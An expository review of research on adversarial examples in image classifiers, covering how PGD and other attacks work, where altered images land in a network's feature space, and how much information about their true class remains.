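# Why adversarial examples cluster by predicted class but keep traces of their true class

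## The pattern and the terms needed to describe it

An image classifier is a program, now usually a neural network, that assigns a picture one label from a fixed list. Someone with access to the network's internals can usually make it mislabel a picture by changing the picture too slightly for a person to notice. An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed slightly so that a model misclassifies it. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) credits Szegedy and colleagues with first noticing the effect in image classifiers. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) reports that on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, the altered pictures were so close to the originals that the human eye could not tell them apart.

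Inside the network, adversarial images tend to cluster with ordinary images of the class the network wrongly predicts, but their activations often still indicate their true class.

### A dog that comes out as a cat

CIFAR-10 is a standard collection of colour photographs in ten classes, each photograph 32 pixels by 32. A network receives a photograph of a dog from this collection as a list of 3,072 numbers, giving the red, green and blue brightness of each of the 1,024 pixels. An attacker slightly changes those numbers so that the network outputs "cat", although a person still sees a dog. The picture's true class is the class of the original image, "dog", and its predicted class is the network's output, "cat".

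A network processes an image's pixels through a series of layers to produce its output. Each layer computes weighted sums of the numbers from the layer below and passes them through a simple non-linear function; the results are the layer's activations. The original and altered dog images start as almost the same list of numbers, but their activations become more different in later layers. *Adversarial Feature Alignment* (2024) tracks this change by giving each test image the class of its nearest neighbour at a given layer. At the first layer, this method was about equally accurate on clean and altered images. In deeper layers, its accuracy moved towards that of the network's own output, and it was closest at the second-to-last layer.

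The last-layer features are the activations just before the final linear layer, a vector $h$ (512 numbers in the standard ResNet-18). *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) treats this vector as the set of features the network uses, since only a linear classifier follows it. That classifier computes a score for each class $k$, called the logit, $z_k = w_k \cdot h + b_k$, where the weights $w_k$ and the offset $b_k$ are set by training. Softmax turns the logits into probabilities that sum to one, and the network outputs the class with the highest logit.

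Suppose the original photograph scores 9 for dog and 4 for cat, and the altered one scores 8.4 for cat, 7 for dog and almost nothing for the other classes. Softmax converts the altered photograph's scores to about 80% cat and 20% dog, but the output is only the label "cat", which leaves out the 20% for dog.

As the picture was altered, it crossed a decision boundary, the set of points where the two highest-scoring classes tie. In the space of last-layer features, the boundary between dog and cat is flat because both logits are linear in $h$. A class mean is the average last-layer feature vector of the unaltered images in one class. Late in training, features tend to concentrate at evenly spaced class means, which researchers call neural collapse, so it is reasonable to measure how close the altered dog image's features are to the cat mean.

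### How an attacker finds the change

A targeted attack aims for one wrong class chosen in advance, while an untargeted attack accepts any wrong class. Carlini and Wagner describe the untargeted kind as a substitute for trying every target and keeping the one that needs the smallest change; it needs less computation but is often less accurate. The distinction affects measurement because the wrong class in an untargeted attack can depend on what the picture originally showed.

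The workhorse is projected gradient descent (PGD), an attack that takes repeated small gradient steps within a fixed limit on the size of the change. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, give the untargeted version, which in slightly simplified notation reads:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{\varepsilon}\left(x^{t} + \alpha \, \operatorname{sign}\left(\nabla_x L(x^{t}, y)\right)\right)$$

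Here $x^t$ is the picture after $t$ steps and $y$ is its true class. The loss $L$ grows as the network gives the true class less probability. The gradient $\nabla_x L$ shows whether raising each pixel value would raise or lower the loss. The sign function keeps only that direction, and the step size $\alpha$ sets how far each value moves. The projection $\Pi_\varepsilon$ then brings back any value that is more than $\varepsilon$ from the original. A targeted attack replaces $y$ with the chosen wrong class and the plus sign with a minus sign, so that each step lowers the loss for "cat" instead of raising the loss for "dog".

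The limit $\varepsilon$ is often 8/255. Image files store each brightness value as a whole number from 0 to 255, and networks usually work with these values rescaled to between 0 and 1. A limit of 8/255 therefore means eight brightness levels, about 3% of the full range, so a value of 120 can become anything from 112 to 128. The limit applies to each value separately, so the attacker may change all 3,072 of them.

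Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, used this limit with ten steps of 2/255 each. Four steps in the same direction move a pixel value to the limit, and the projection then keeps it there unless the gradient changes sign. His targeted attacks made a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 predict the chosen wrong class in 99.6% of cases. Ten steps is few by some standards. *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent* (2025) warns that a reliable estimate of robustness may require setting the maximum number of steps in the thousands.

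Mądry and colleagues started PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images and found that the runs ended at very similar loss values. They conjectured from this that no attack using only gradients would do much better than PGD. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) still describes PGD as the standard benchmark attack.

PGD's formula does not make it stop at the decision boundary. If the third step already gets the dog classified as a cat, the remaining seven can move the image further into the cat region. DeepFool, by contrast, moves the image towards the nearest boundary and stops once it is across. Carlini and Wagner's attacks have a setting for the margin by which the wrong class must win. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) points out that at a margin of zero, any further slight change may flip the label back. Where an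 altered image lands therefore depends on which attack made it and how long the attack ran.

### Three claims that are easy to run together

The grouping claim is that altered images with the same predicted class lie close together in the network's later layers, among or near the unaltered images of that class. *Diminishing the Effect of Adversarial Perturbations via Refining Feature Representation* (2019) reports that altered images sat within the wrong classes in these layers. It bases this on maps made with t-SNE, a method that reduces long vectors to points in two dimensions and is designed to keep neighbours together.

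The decoding claim is that the activations still hold information about the true class once the predicted class is known. Such information is a trace of the true class. Researchers usually look for traces with a probe, a simple classifier trained on a network's activations to test what can be read from them. A less direct sign comes from *FDA* (2019), which describes reconstructing pictures from the features of PGD-altered images. The reconstructions looked remarkably like those from the clean originals, but this comparison is qualitative and does not measure how often the true class can be recovered.

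Under the stronger sub-cluster claim, images that share a predicted class also form distinct groups by true class. The images classified as "cat" would then include a group of dog images and a group of horse images, with a gap between them.

Even if altered images group by predicted class, a probe may not be able to decode their true class. If every altered image with the output "cat" landed exactly on the cat mean, former dogs and former horses would have identical features, and a probe could not distinguish them. The same would be true if the images were scattered around the cat mean, as long as the scatter was unrelated to their true class.

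Decoding does not imply sub-clusters either. Suppose that former dogs and former horses are equally common in the "cat" pile and differ along one direction only, each following a bell curve, with the two averages one standard deviation apart. The best possible guess from that direction is right about 69% of the time, against 50% by chance, so there is a trace of the true class. But the two curves overlap so much that their sum has a single hump, and nobody looking at the pile would see two groups. Even perfect decoding does not imply sub-clusters. If the pile were an evenly filled disc with all the former dogs in the left half and all the former horses in the right, a straight line would sort every image correctly, but there would be no gap between the two halves.

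Published maps make this confusion easy. *Using Single-Step Adversarial Training to Defend Iterative Adversarial Examples* (2020) shows that in an ordinarily trained network, the altered images of one true class split into several small groups away from their clean counterparts. The map follows that class across all the wrong labels its images received, so we would expect one small group per wrong label from the grouping claim alone, even though the groups look like sub-clusters. Testing for sub-clusters requires holding the predicted class fixed and comparing the true classes inside it.

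### What the wrong label already gives away

The predicted class is itself a clue to the true class, so a probe may recover the true class without detecting a trace of it in the activations. Suppose a network labels 100 altered images "truck", and 60 of them were cars and 40 were ships. Guessing "car" every time, without looking at the activations, would be right 60% of the time. The accuracy reached by guessing the true class from the predicted class alone is called the label-only baseline. For a whole test set, it is the share of images whose true class is the most common one among images with the same predicted class.

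To show a trace of the true class, a probe must score above that figure. A score of 58% on the "truck" images would not be evidence of a trace, even though random guessing among nine classes would score only 11%. The network's own final layer reads the predicted class off the last-layer features, so a probe can easily do the same and reach 60% without picking up anything else.

Real attacks produce lopsided tables of this kind. *Understanding and Diagnosing Vulnerability under Adversarial Attacks* (2020) gives one for an untargeted attack on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. The classifier labelled 77.0% of the 3s and 65.8% of the 6s as 5. With equal numbers of each digit, guessing that every altered image it labelled 5 was originally a 3 would be right about 38% of the time.

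*On the reversibility of adversarial attacks* (Li, Sánchez-Matilla and colleagues, 2022) recorded which classes each wrong label tended to come from, then used that record to guess the true class of new altered images from the wrong label alone. On MNIST, against an untargeted one-step gradient attack, the guesses were right for 39.8% of images, where chance was 11.1%. To show a trace of the true class in that setting, a method therefore has to guess correctly for more than 39.8% of images.

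The imbalance arises because an untargeted attack tends to end in a class that was already a close runner-up. Li and colleagues also attacked a ResNet-50 trained to sort photographs into 365 kinds of scene. The wrong label was the class the network had originally ranked second in 66% of cases with DeepFool and 41% with the one-step attack. *Adversarial Example in Remote Sensing Image Recognition* (2019) similarly reports that the wrong classes for remote-sensing images were mostly ones whose features lay close to those of the true class.

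The baseline, which is the accuracy of guessing the true class from the predicted label alone, can range from chance to certainty depending on how the attacker picks the target. When Li and colleagues drew targets at random, this guess was right 0.33% of the time on the ResNet-50, barely above the 0.27% expected by chance, compared with 12.5% for the untargeted one-step attack. Ilyas and colleagues built one of their datasets with a fixed rule that assigned each true class its own target. Anyone who knows such a rule can recover the true class from the predicted class every time, so even a perfect probe cannot demonstrate a trace. Random targets give the cleanest test, and a decoding accuracy is nearly impossible to interpret without its baseline.

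### Two explanations

In the decision-boundary account, the attack pushes the image just far enough to cross the decision boundary. Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, argue that the boundary can separate two classes well and still lie very close to the data, so that a small step in the right direction crosses it. On this view, the label flips although little else about the image changes, so it is unsurprising if much of the dog remains.

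According to the feature account, the change adds evidence for the new class that is real but imperceptible to people, and the evidence for the old class stays. Ilyas and colleagues hold that ordinary photographs contain both non-robust features, which are faint patterns that predict the class but that a small change can reverse, and robust features, which survive such a change. After a targeted attack on the dog photograph, the non-robust features indicate "cat" and the robust features still indicate "dog".

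*Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) proposes that the faint patterns are entangled with the visible ones. Another line of work points to superposition, in which a layer represents more features than it has dimensions, so that features share directions and interfere. The two main accounts are compatible. Nakkiran constructed adversarial examples that seem to carry no useful features of the new class. In *Discussion and Author Responses* (2019), Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues replied that they had meant to claim only that adversarial examples from standard attacks such as PGD work at least partly through features, not that all adversarial examples do.

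## Where altered images land in the last hidden layer

Both explanations start from the observation that altered images land among images of the class the network predicts. The most precise measurements of this come from networks that researchers kept training long after the networks stopped making errors on their training images. In these networks, the unaltered images form a nearly perfect geometric pattern, which makes it easy to tell where an altered image lands.

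### Neural collapse

Papyan and colleagues described this pattern in 2020 and named it neural collapse, according to Su, Zhang and colleagues (2023) in *On the Robustness of Neural Collapse and the Neural Collapse of Robustness*. It has four parts. The features of each class shrink towards their class mean, so that all the training images of dogs end up with nearly the same 512 numbers. The class means settle at equal distances from their common centre, with the same angle between every pair. The final layer's weight vector $w_k$ for class $k$ comes to point in the same direction as that class's mean. The network then predicts the class with the nearest mean.

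The size of the angle depends only on the number of classes. Let $\mu_G$ be the average of all the features, and let $u_c$ be the arrow from $\mu_G$ to the mean of class $c$, rescaled to length one. If there are $C$ classes of equal size, the arrows from $\mu_G$ to the class means cancel out, because $\mu_G$ is the average of those means. If the arrows also have equal lengths, the $u_c$ add up to zero, and so the squared length of their sum is zero too:

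$$0 = \Big\|\sum_c u_c\Big\|^2 = C + C(C-1)\cos\theta \quad\Rightarrow\quad \cos\theta = -\frac{1}{C-1}$$

The first term comes from each arrow's dot product with itself, and the second from the $C(C-1)$ dot products between different arrows. For ten classes the cosine is −1/9, an angle of 96.38 degrees, which is the furthest apart that ten arrows can all be. For a hundred classes the angle is 90.58 degrees.

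Subtracting the common centre matters here because the angle between two raw feature vectors cannot exceed 90 degrees in a standard ResNet-18, whose last-layer features are averages of non-negative numbers.

### Leaping from one class mean to another

Su and colleagues trained two convolutional networks, ResNet18 and VGG11, on CIFAR-10 for 400 passes through the training images. They then attacked those images with untargeted PGD, using ten steps of 2/255 and a limit of 8/255, which reduced the networks' accuracy to zero. Random noise of about the same size hardly disturbed the pattern, so the effect comes from the direction of the change rather than its size.

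When the altered images were grouped by true class, the regular pattern disappeared and the class averages formed no meaningful structure. This doesn't show that the true class has vanished from the features. An untargeted attack sends some dog images to "cat", some to "horse" and some to "deer", so their average falls somewhere in between, whether or not each image still carries a trace of "dog".

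Grouping the same images by predicted class restored much of the pattern. The average of everything the network labelled "cat" pointed in nearly the same direction as the mean of the real cats. Su and colleagues describe these angles as generally small, comparing 0.2 radians (11.4 degrees) with the 96.38 degrees between classes. The lengths varied more, with some predicted-class averages much closer to the common centre than others, whereas the clean class means were all about equally far from it. Su and colleagues call the movement "cluster leaping" and also saw it on CIFAR-100, though the plots of angles and lengths each come from a single training run.

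Untargeted attacks also fill the classes unevenly, which undermines any test for a regular pattern. Su and colleagues therefore ran a targeted attack that sent each class to the next one on the list: airplanes to "automobile", automobiles to "bird", and so on, with trucks sent to "airplane". The attack succeeded every time. The averages of the altered images were again spread at nearly equal angles and again pointed towards the clean means of their target classes, with unequal lengths. But the images within each group did not shrink to a point as the clean ones had, and any trace of the true class would have to be in that remaining scatter. Su and colleagues write in their introduction that the altered images land "almost exactly" on the target's class mean. Their measurements support this for the direction of the group averages, but much less for the individual images.

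### How much of this the output rule forces

Some of the grouping by predicted class follows by definition. A collapsed network assigns each image to the class with the nearest mean, so an altered image that it classifies as "cat" must lie nearer to the cat mean than to any other class mean.

However, the rule doesn't require an image labelled "cat" to be close to the cat mean. The label flips halfway between the dog and cat means, about 48 degrees from each, and an attack could stop there. The averages found are far closer to the cat mean. Su and colleagues also point out that an untargeted attack is designed only to move images away from "dog". Its formula includes no other class, so they did not assume that the features would line up with one.

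PGD's loss partly explains why altered images cluster by predicted class. Suppose PGD has altered a dog image so that the network classifies it as a cat. Once "cat" has nearly all the probability, the loss can rise further only if the cat logit grows relative to the dog logit. The remaining steps therefore push the features further in the direction $w_\text{cat} - w_\text{dog}$, and in a collapsed network $w_\text{cat}$ points toward the cat mean.

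Averaging can hide how far individual images are from a class mean. Suppose an attack takes one image from each of the other nine classes and moves it exactly halfway to the cat mean. Each image is then 48 degrees from the cat mean, but their average points straight at it because their components in other directions cancel out. The average differs from the real cat mean only in length, which is 44% as long. So the small angles in the untargeted test do not prove that individual images moved far, and the unequal lengths could come partly from this kind of cancelling.

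The targeted test addresses this worry because every image labelled "automobile" in it started as an airplane, so there are no traces of different true classes to cancel out in the average. If the images had stopped halfway, their average would have been 48 degrees away from the target mean. The averages pointed close to the target means, so the images did move most of the way.

The same design means the targeted test can't reveal sub-clusters, because each predicted class contains only one true class. The label-only baseline is also 100%, as it is whenever each true class has its own fixed target. Random targets would have kept the classes balanced and put nine true classes into each predicted class.

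These measurements also come mainly from training images. Su and colleagues confirmed in their own networks that neural collapse does not fully hold on test images, even unaltered ones. The features of a new photograph are more scattered even before any alteration, so a jump from one corner to another is an idealised description of what happens to it.

### Early layers and adversarially trained networks

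Su and colleagues repeated the measurements in earlier layers of the network. At each layer, they computed the class means of the clean training images and assigned each altered image to the class with the nearest mean. In the early layers of the ordinarily trained networks, this rule found the true class for about 40% of the altered images, compared with 10% by chance. This held for both training and test images, even though the attack had reduced the full network's accuracy to around zero. The share fell in later layers.

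In those early layers, the altered images were also grouped by true class about as tightly as the clean ones, which suggests that the attack has hardly taken effect there. Nearest-mean classification is crude, so 40% is a minimum for how often the true class can be recovered from the early layers. But Su and colleagues do not report a label-only baseline, so we cannot tell how much those layers add to what can be inferred from the wrong label alone.

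In adversarial training, the network trains on PGD-altered images, made afresh on every pass, and learns to give them their true labels. Su and colleagues trained networks this way until they made no errors on clean or altered training images. The last-layer features of both sets then formed the regular pattern, and the two patterns coincided, though the altered images were somewhat more spread out around the shared means. These networks predict the true class of each altered training image, so the result agrees with the one from ordinary networks, where the features also follow the predicted class. Altered test images did not form the pattern, and the adversarially trained networks classified fewer than 40% of them correctly.

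A robust network does not need this pattern either. TRADES, another training method, rewards accuracy on clean images and penalises any difference between the outputs for an image and its altered version. Su and colleagues found that networks trained this way fitted their training data just as well, but their features were roughly ten times as spread out and the class means did not settle at equal angles.

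### Attacks that leave images near their true class

All the results so far come from PGD, which moves images farther than other attacks do. In *Examining the Proximity of Adversarial Examples to Class Manifolds in Deep Networks*, Pócoš, Bečková and Farkaš (2022) compared four untargeted attacks on three small networks, two trained on MNIST and one on CIFAR-10. They wanted to know whether altered images leave the manifold of their true class, which is the region of a layer's activation space that images of that class occupy.

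PGD limits the largest change to any one pixel value. Carlini and Wagner's attack searches for the change with the smallest length, measured as the square root of the summed squares of the pixel changes. A variant keeps the sum of the absolute changes small. The last attack, which Pócoš and colleagues designed, changes one pixel at a time and stops as soon as the predicted label changes.

The measure was the share of true-class images among each altered image's nearest neighbours, counting only training images from the true and predicted classes. In the first layers, most neighbours came from the true class under every attack. In later layers, the results differed by attack. PGD tended to reverse the balance completely. In the CIFAR-10 network and one of the MNIST networks, almost all the neighbours came from the predicted class after several layers. The one-pixel-at-a-time attack ended with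 a slight majority of predicted-class neighbours. With Carlini and Wagner's attack and its variant, the altered images often still had more neighbours from the true class, even near the last hidden layer.

The size of the change cannot fully explain how far an image moves. On CIFAR-10, the average overall length of the change was 0.21 for Carlini and Wagner's attack and 1.46 for PGD, which fits the idea that larger changes move an image further. But the one-pixel-at-a-time attack had the largest average, 2.19, and moved images only barely into the predicted class. A better guess is that the distance depends on when the attack stops. PGD uses all its steps, while the other attacks search for a change that is just large enough to alter the prediction.

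Pócoš and colleagues checked this with a second method, because layers differ in size and distances cannot be compared between them. They described the activations of an altered image as a weighted blend of the activations of nearby training images. Then they blended the training images themselves with the same weights and measured how far the result lay from images of the true class and of the predicted class. Approximating a manifold with a few neighbours is an established shortcut; *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization* (2018) uses 50 to approximate the manifold of the images themselves. The results agreed with the neighbour counts. PGD had the largest effect, and in the two convolutional networks most of the shift happened in the last few hidden layers.

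Bečková (2024) revisits these experiments in *Adversarial Attacks and Their Effect on Neural Networks in Classification Tasks* and highlights an odd result. The network misclassifies some altered images even though, at the last hidden layer, they are closer to their true class than to their predicted class. The thesis does not explain why.

One fairly ordinary explanation is that the choice between "dog" and "cat" depends only on where the features lie along a single direction, $w_\text{cat} - w_\text{dog}$, while a distance counts all directions equally. In a network whose features have not collapsed, an image can be just across the boundary in that direction and still resemble the dogs in every other. Nobody has tested whether this explains Bečková's cases.

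Pócoš and colleagues' evidence is more limited than Su and colleagues'. They plot the neighbour counts for only three pairs of classes per network, chosen because each had about a hundred altered images, and their CIFAR-10 network classified only 87.2% of unaltered images correctly. Still, the evidence is enough to qualify the claim that altered images group with their predicted class. Images altered by PGD do so in the last hidden layer, but images altered by an attack that barely pushes them across the decision boundary often do not.

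### What two-dimensional maps can show

Many papers on this subject show a map, usually drawn with t-SNE or UMAP, instead of a measurement. It helps to know how these methods work before trusting the maps.

t-SNE turns the distances between feature vectors into neighbour probabilities. It places a bell curve around each point and adjusts the width, point by point, until each has roughly a chosen number of effective neighbours, which is a setting named the perplexity. It then moves dots around on a flat page until the neighbour probabilities on the page match the original ones as closely as possible. On the page it uses a curve with fatter tails. UMAP follows a similar procedure with different formulas for the probabilities and for the match.

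Both methods can create clusters that aren't in the data. Because t-SNE sets the kernel width separately for each point, dense and sparse regions can look alike, and with a low perplexity an evenly filled cloud can break into islands. Its fat-tailed distribution puts little penalty on drawing moderately distant points far apart, so a region where the points merely thin out can become a clean gap. Bečková warns that t-SNE's result depends heavily on its parameters.

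These maps can also hide clusters that exist. Suppose the altered dog and horse images classified as "cat" differ along only one of 512 directions, with averages three standard deviations apart, and the spread within each group is the same in every direction. The images form two clear humps along that one direction, and a single cutoff sorts 93% of them correctly. But the typical distance between two images is about 32.0 standard deviations if they share a true class and 32.1 if they do not. Since the map relies on which images are near each other, it can easily show the two groups as one.

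Steinberg and Munro (2021), in *Visualizing Representations of Adversarially Perturbed Inputs*, tried to measure how far such maps can be trusted. They attacked the 9,276 CIFAR-10 test images that a ResNet-style network had classified correctly, and mapped the 512 last-layer features to two dimensions in several ways. They scored each map by the share of altered images whose nearest unaltered image on the map belonged to the class the network had assigned to the altered one. They used the one-step gradient attack, a ten-step version of it that is close to PGD, and Carlini and Wagner's attack, and limited the perturbation to 3/255 for the first two.

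| How Steinberg and Munro made the map | One-step attack | Ten-step attack | Carlini and Wagner's attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| UMAP, all images together | 86% | 99.5% | 35% |
| t-SNE, all images together | 86% | 99.5% | 21% |
| PCA, all images together | 29% | 41% | 20% |
| UMAP, fitted to unaltered images only | 16% | 14% | 12% |

PCA is a linear method that keeps the two directions in which the data vary most. The middle column shows how much the method matters. The features are identical in all four rows, but the altered images sit with their predicted class 99.5% of the time on one UMAP map and 14% of the time on another. Someone who saw only the second map would conclude that there was no grouping.

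UMAP and t-SNE do not use class labels, so a score of 99.5% is decent evidence that images altered in ten steps lie among images of their predicted class. The score is less useful for choosing between maps when the question is whether this grouping exists, because maps that show the grouping score higher.

Steinberg and Munro suspect that their score may not suit Carlini and Wagner's attack, where it was lowest. But the low scores may be correct. On their map, the airplanes altered by that attack sit just outside the airplane cluster, where we would expect images that have barely crossed a boundary. Pócoš and colleagues found the same thing by counting neighbours instead of using a map.

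### Near the predicted class, but not always mixed in with it

Several maps suggest that altered images lie next to the unaltered images of their predicted class but remain partly separate from them. In *Learning to Separate Clusters of Adversarial Representations for Robust Adversarial Detection*, Joe, Hamm and colleagues (2020) trained a network on MNIST to place each digit near a fixed centre, then altered digits to resemble each of the other classes. On a t-SNE map, the altered digits formed their own clusters near the centre of the target class, overlapping with the real ones. This surprised Joe and colleagues because the altered digits came from many classes that look nothing like the target.

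The closeness to the centre is expected, since their attack directly minimised the distance to it. The attack also allowed changes of up to 30% of the brightness range, about ten times the usual limit for colour photographs. More informatively, they found similar overlaps in an ordinary classifier and in several networks built to detect attacks.

In Bečková's UMAP plot of an MNIST network, PGD-altered images lie quite far from the unaltered ones, while images from the other three attacks lie closer and sometimes share the same regions. This need not contradict the neighbour counts, in which PGD images were the most thoroughly surrounded by the wrong class. Those counts record which of two classes is nearer, so an image's nearest neighbours can all belong to the wrong class and still be some distance from it.

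In *Exploring Layerwise Adversarial Robustness Through the Lens of t-SNE*, Valentim, Antunes and Lourenço (2024) used t-SNE to map how two CIFAR-10 networks represent images, one designed by people and one produced by evolutionary search. They attacked both with a refined version of PGD run for 100 steps. At some layers of each network, they counted how many altered images stayed closer on the map to their own originals than those originals were to any image of another class. Nearly all did in the first layers, and almost none did by the end. At the last layer, the unaltered images formed one cluster per class, while the altered images formed clusters with mixed true labels.

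That layer is the last one before softmax, so the map shows the ten logits rather than the last-layer features. It leaves out any detail in those features that doesn't affect the logits.

### Whether true classes form sub-clusters

The mixed clusters are weak evidence against the sub-cluster claim. If altered images of dogs and horses formed clearly separate groups among the images labelled "cat", a map coloured by true label might show patches of a single colour. Valentim and colleagues describe mixtures, but they were not looking for patches, and a map of ten logits is poorly suited to showing them. Joe and colleagues' opening map is coloured by predicted label, so it is not evidence either way.

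Steinberg and Munro's maps contain a hint in the other direction. Airplanes labelled "ship" filled only the leftmost part of the ship cluster after the one-step attack and only the rightmost part after the ten-step attack, so their position depended on the attack as well as on what the picture originally showed. Attacked automobiles, by contrast, spread fairly evenly through the truck cluster. Each plot marks the altered images of only one true class, so checking whether true classes separate inside "ship" would require marking the former trucks and birds there too.

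*Visualizing and Analyzing the Topology of Neuron Activations in Deep Adversarial Training* (Zhou, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) looks for clusters without flattening the data first. It uses mapper graphs, in which each node is a cluster of activations found in the original high-dimensional space and a line joins two nodes that share members. The paper uses these graphs to compare attacks of different strengths and to find regions where a network is often wrong. Stronger attacks made the images harder to tell apart. Mapper graphs could also be used to study the images that share one predicted class.

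None of these studies directly measures whether true classes form sub-clusters within a predicted class. A suitable experiment would choose targets at random, so that each predicted class received equal numbers of images from the other nine. It would then test each predicted class separately for gaps between the true classes in the full feature space, with shuffled true labels as a comparison. The networks are also a narrow sample, mostly small or medium-sized convolutional classifiers trained on MNIST, CIFAR or a ten-class subset of ImageNet. The most recent study dates from 2024, so they don't show whether the grouping looks the same in vision or vision-language models from 2025 or 2026.

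## Recovering the true class from an altered image

The maps and neighbour counts show where altered images end up, but not how much information about the true class is left there. To measure that, several groups have tried to work out the true class of altered images and counted how often they got it right. The most restricted method uses only the wrong label. Others use all the logits, the activations of every layer, or the network's outputs for copies of the image with random noise added.

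Recovering the true class is trivial with enough information. A person can see at once that the altered photograph shows a dog, and a method that can recover the pixels might also identify the dog without finding any trace of the true class in the last layer. So a high recovery rate is interesting only if it beats the label-only baseline, and even then we need to check where in the network the information came from.

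### Guessing from the wrong label alone

The method of Li and colleagues, which supplied the earlier examples of the label-only baseline, starts with a set of ordinary images. It records the probabilities that the network gives for each image, attacks the image and notes the wrong class. For each wrong class $j$, it then averages the recorded probabilities of all the images that ended up there:

$$p_j^k = \frac{1}{1+n_j}\left(\frac{1}{D}+\sum_{x \to j} p(k \mid x)\right)$$

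Here $n_j$ is the number of recorded images that the attack sent to class $j$, and the sum runs over those images. $p(k \mid x)$ is the probability that the network gave class $k$ before the attack, and $D$ is the number of classes. The $1/D$ acts like one extra image for which every class is equally likely, so the formula still works if no recorded image ended up in class $j$. When the network labels a new altered image $j$, the method uses the class $k$ with the largest $p_j^k$ as its estimate of the true class.

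Suppose a ten-class network classified three recorded images as "truck" after an attack. Before the attack, it gave them probabilities of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.1 for "car", and 0.05, 0.2 and 0.85 for "ship". The averages are (0.1 + 1.7)/4 = 0.45 for "car" and (0.1 + 1.1)/4 = 0.30 for "ship", so the method guesses "car" for every new image that the network classifies as "truck".

The method never uses true labels. It tries to recover the network's original prediction, which is the true class only when the network classified the unaltered image correctly. This difference matters little on MNIST, because the network, a small one called LeNet, classified 97.35% of the unaltered training digits correctly. Li and colleagues built the record from the training images. On the 10,000 test images, the guess matched the original prediction 40.2% of the time and the true class 39.8% of the time.

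The difference between matching the original prediction and matching the true class is larger on the 365 kinds of scene, where ResNet-50 classified only 54% of unaltered images correctly. Under the untargeted one-step attack, the guess matched the original prediction for 16.3% of images and the true class for 12.5%. With DeepFool, the figures were 18.7% and 13.2%. A record that used true labels could match the true class slightly more often, so 12.5% is a minimum for the label-only baseline's accuracy in this setting.

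Li and colleagues found that DeepFool usually changes the predicted class to the network's original second choice. This finding needs some caution because the percentages for the two ResNets are all whole multiples of 1/76, so they may come from as few as 76 images.

A much larger count supports the same conclusion. In *Analysing Adversarial Examples for Deep Learning*, Jung, Akhtar and Hassan (2021) ran 16 untargeted attacks on four ImageNet networks using 1,000 images, which produced 64,000 altered images. The network's second choice for the clean image became its output in 52.2% of cases, and its third, fourth or fifth choice did in another 21.4%. The networks classified one photograph of jeans as "miniskirt" in 63 of 64 attempts. In one of those 63, the attack raised the probability of "miniskirt" from 1.02% to 99.34%.

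Jung and colleagues also found that the wrong label depended more on the network than on the attack. Two closely related attacks gave the same label for 973 of the 1,000 images on one network, but on another network, two less similar attacks agreed on only 274. A baseline calculated for one attack therefore can't be assumed to apply to another.

Choosing the target in advance doesn't always make the label uninformative either. In one of Li and colleagues' attacks, the target was the class that the network considered least likely for the original image. The least likely scene for a photograph of a beach tends to be the least likely scene for other beaches too, so the target still depends on what the picture shows. The label-only method found the true class for 5.1% of these images on ResNet-50, far more often than with random targets. (Li and colleagues' text puts recovery of the original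 prediction under random targets at 0.10% to 0.17%. Those are the network's own accuracies on the altered images, and their table gives 0.15% to 0.31% for recovery.)

Li and colleagues also tried requiring the attack to reach a minimum probability for the wrong class. On AlexNet, an older and less accurate network, the untargeted attack gave the wrong class an average probability of 48% without this requirement, and the method recovered the original prediction for 15.8% of images. Recovery fell to 10.3% when the minimum was 60%, and to 8.3% when it was 90%. The researchers think the usual runner-up class often can't reach such a high probability, so the attack ends in some other class and the pattern of wrong labels becomes less regular.

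The experiment shows only that the label-only baseline falls as the attack gets more confident, so anyone who compares weak and strong attacks needs a separate baseline for each. The drop isn't evidence that confident attacks erase the true class from the features, because the method doesn't use the features. Confident attacks may also erase it, since they push the image further past the boundary.

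### What the other logits add

In the earlier example, the altered dog scored 8.4 for cat and 7 for dog, so "dog" was still in second place. If the true class usually stays near the top of the ranking, the logits contain information about it that the predicted label leaves out.

Li and colleagues report how often the true class of an altered image had one of the five highest logits. They use this number to measure how much damage each attack does, but it is also a useful comparison for their label-only method when that method is allowed five guesses. All figures here are for ResNet-50 on the scene photographs.

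| Attack | True class among five guesses from the label alone | True class among the five highest logits | Output is the true class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random target | 1.3% | 9.3% | 0.1% |
| Least likely class as target | 15.4% | 0.7% | 0.0% |
| Untargeted, one step | 32.8% | 64.1% | 16.7% |
| DeepFool | 36.5% | 82.6% | 42.5% |

The 64.1% for the untargeted one-step attack includes the 16.7% of images for which the network's output was the true class. This can happen when the attack fails, or when the network was wrong to begin with and the attack pushes it to the right answer. The true class ranked second to fifth for another 47.3% of all images, or 57% of those the network still got wrong. Adding the whole 16.7% to the label-only method's score brings it to 49.5%, still well below 64.1%, so the logits beat the label here.

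The DeepFool row is less informative, although its result looks more impressive. More than two-fifths of those images were classified as their true class, and adding that share to the label-only score gives 79.0%, close to the 82.6% from the logits.

When targets were chosen at random, so that the label contained almost no information about the true class, the true class still had one of the five highest logits for 9.3% of images. That is about seven times the success rate of five guesses based on the label. The true class was in the top five for 85% of the unaltered images, so most of the original ranking is lost, but some trace remains. The network computes its logits directly from the last-layer features, so any information in the logits must also be in those features.

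Checking whether the true class is in the top five is also a crude test for a trace. With the least likely class as the target, the logits did far worse than the label, and even worse than the 1.4% that five random picks would give. Presumably, the classes that score well alongside an unlikely target look nothing like the original image. A trained decoder could learn that a very low score for "beach" is a clue that the image was a beach, but reading down the ranking would miss it. The 9.3% therefore underestimates how much information about the true class the logits contain.

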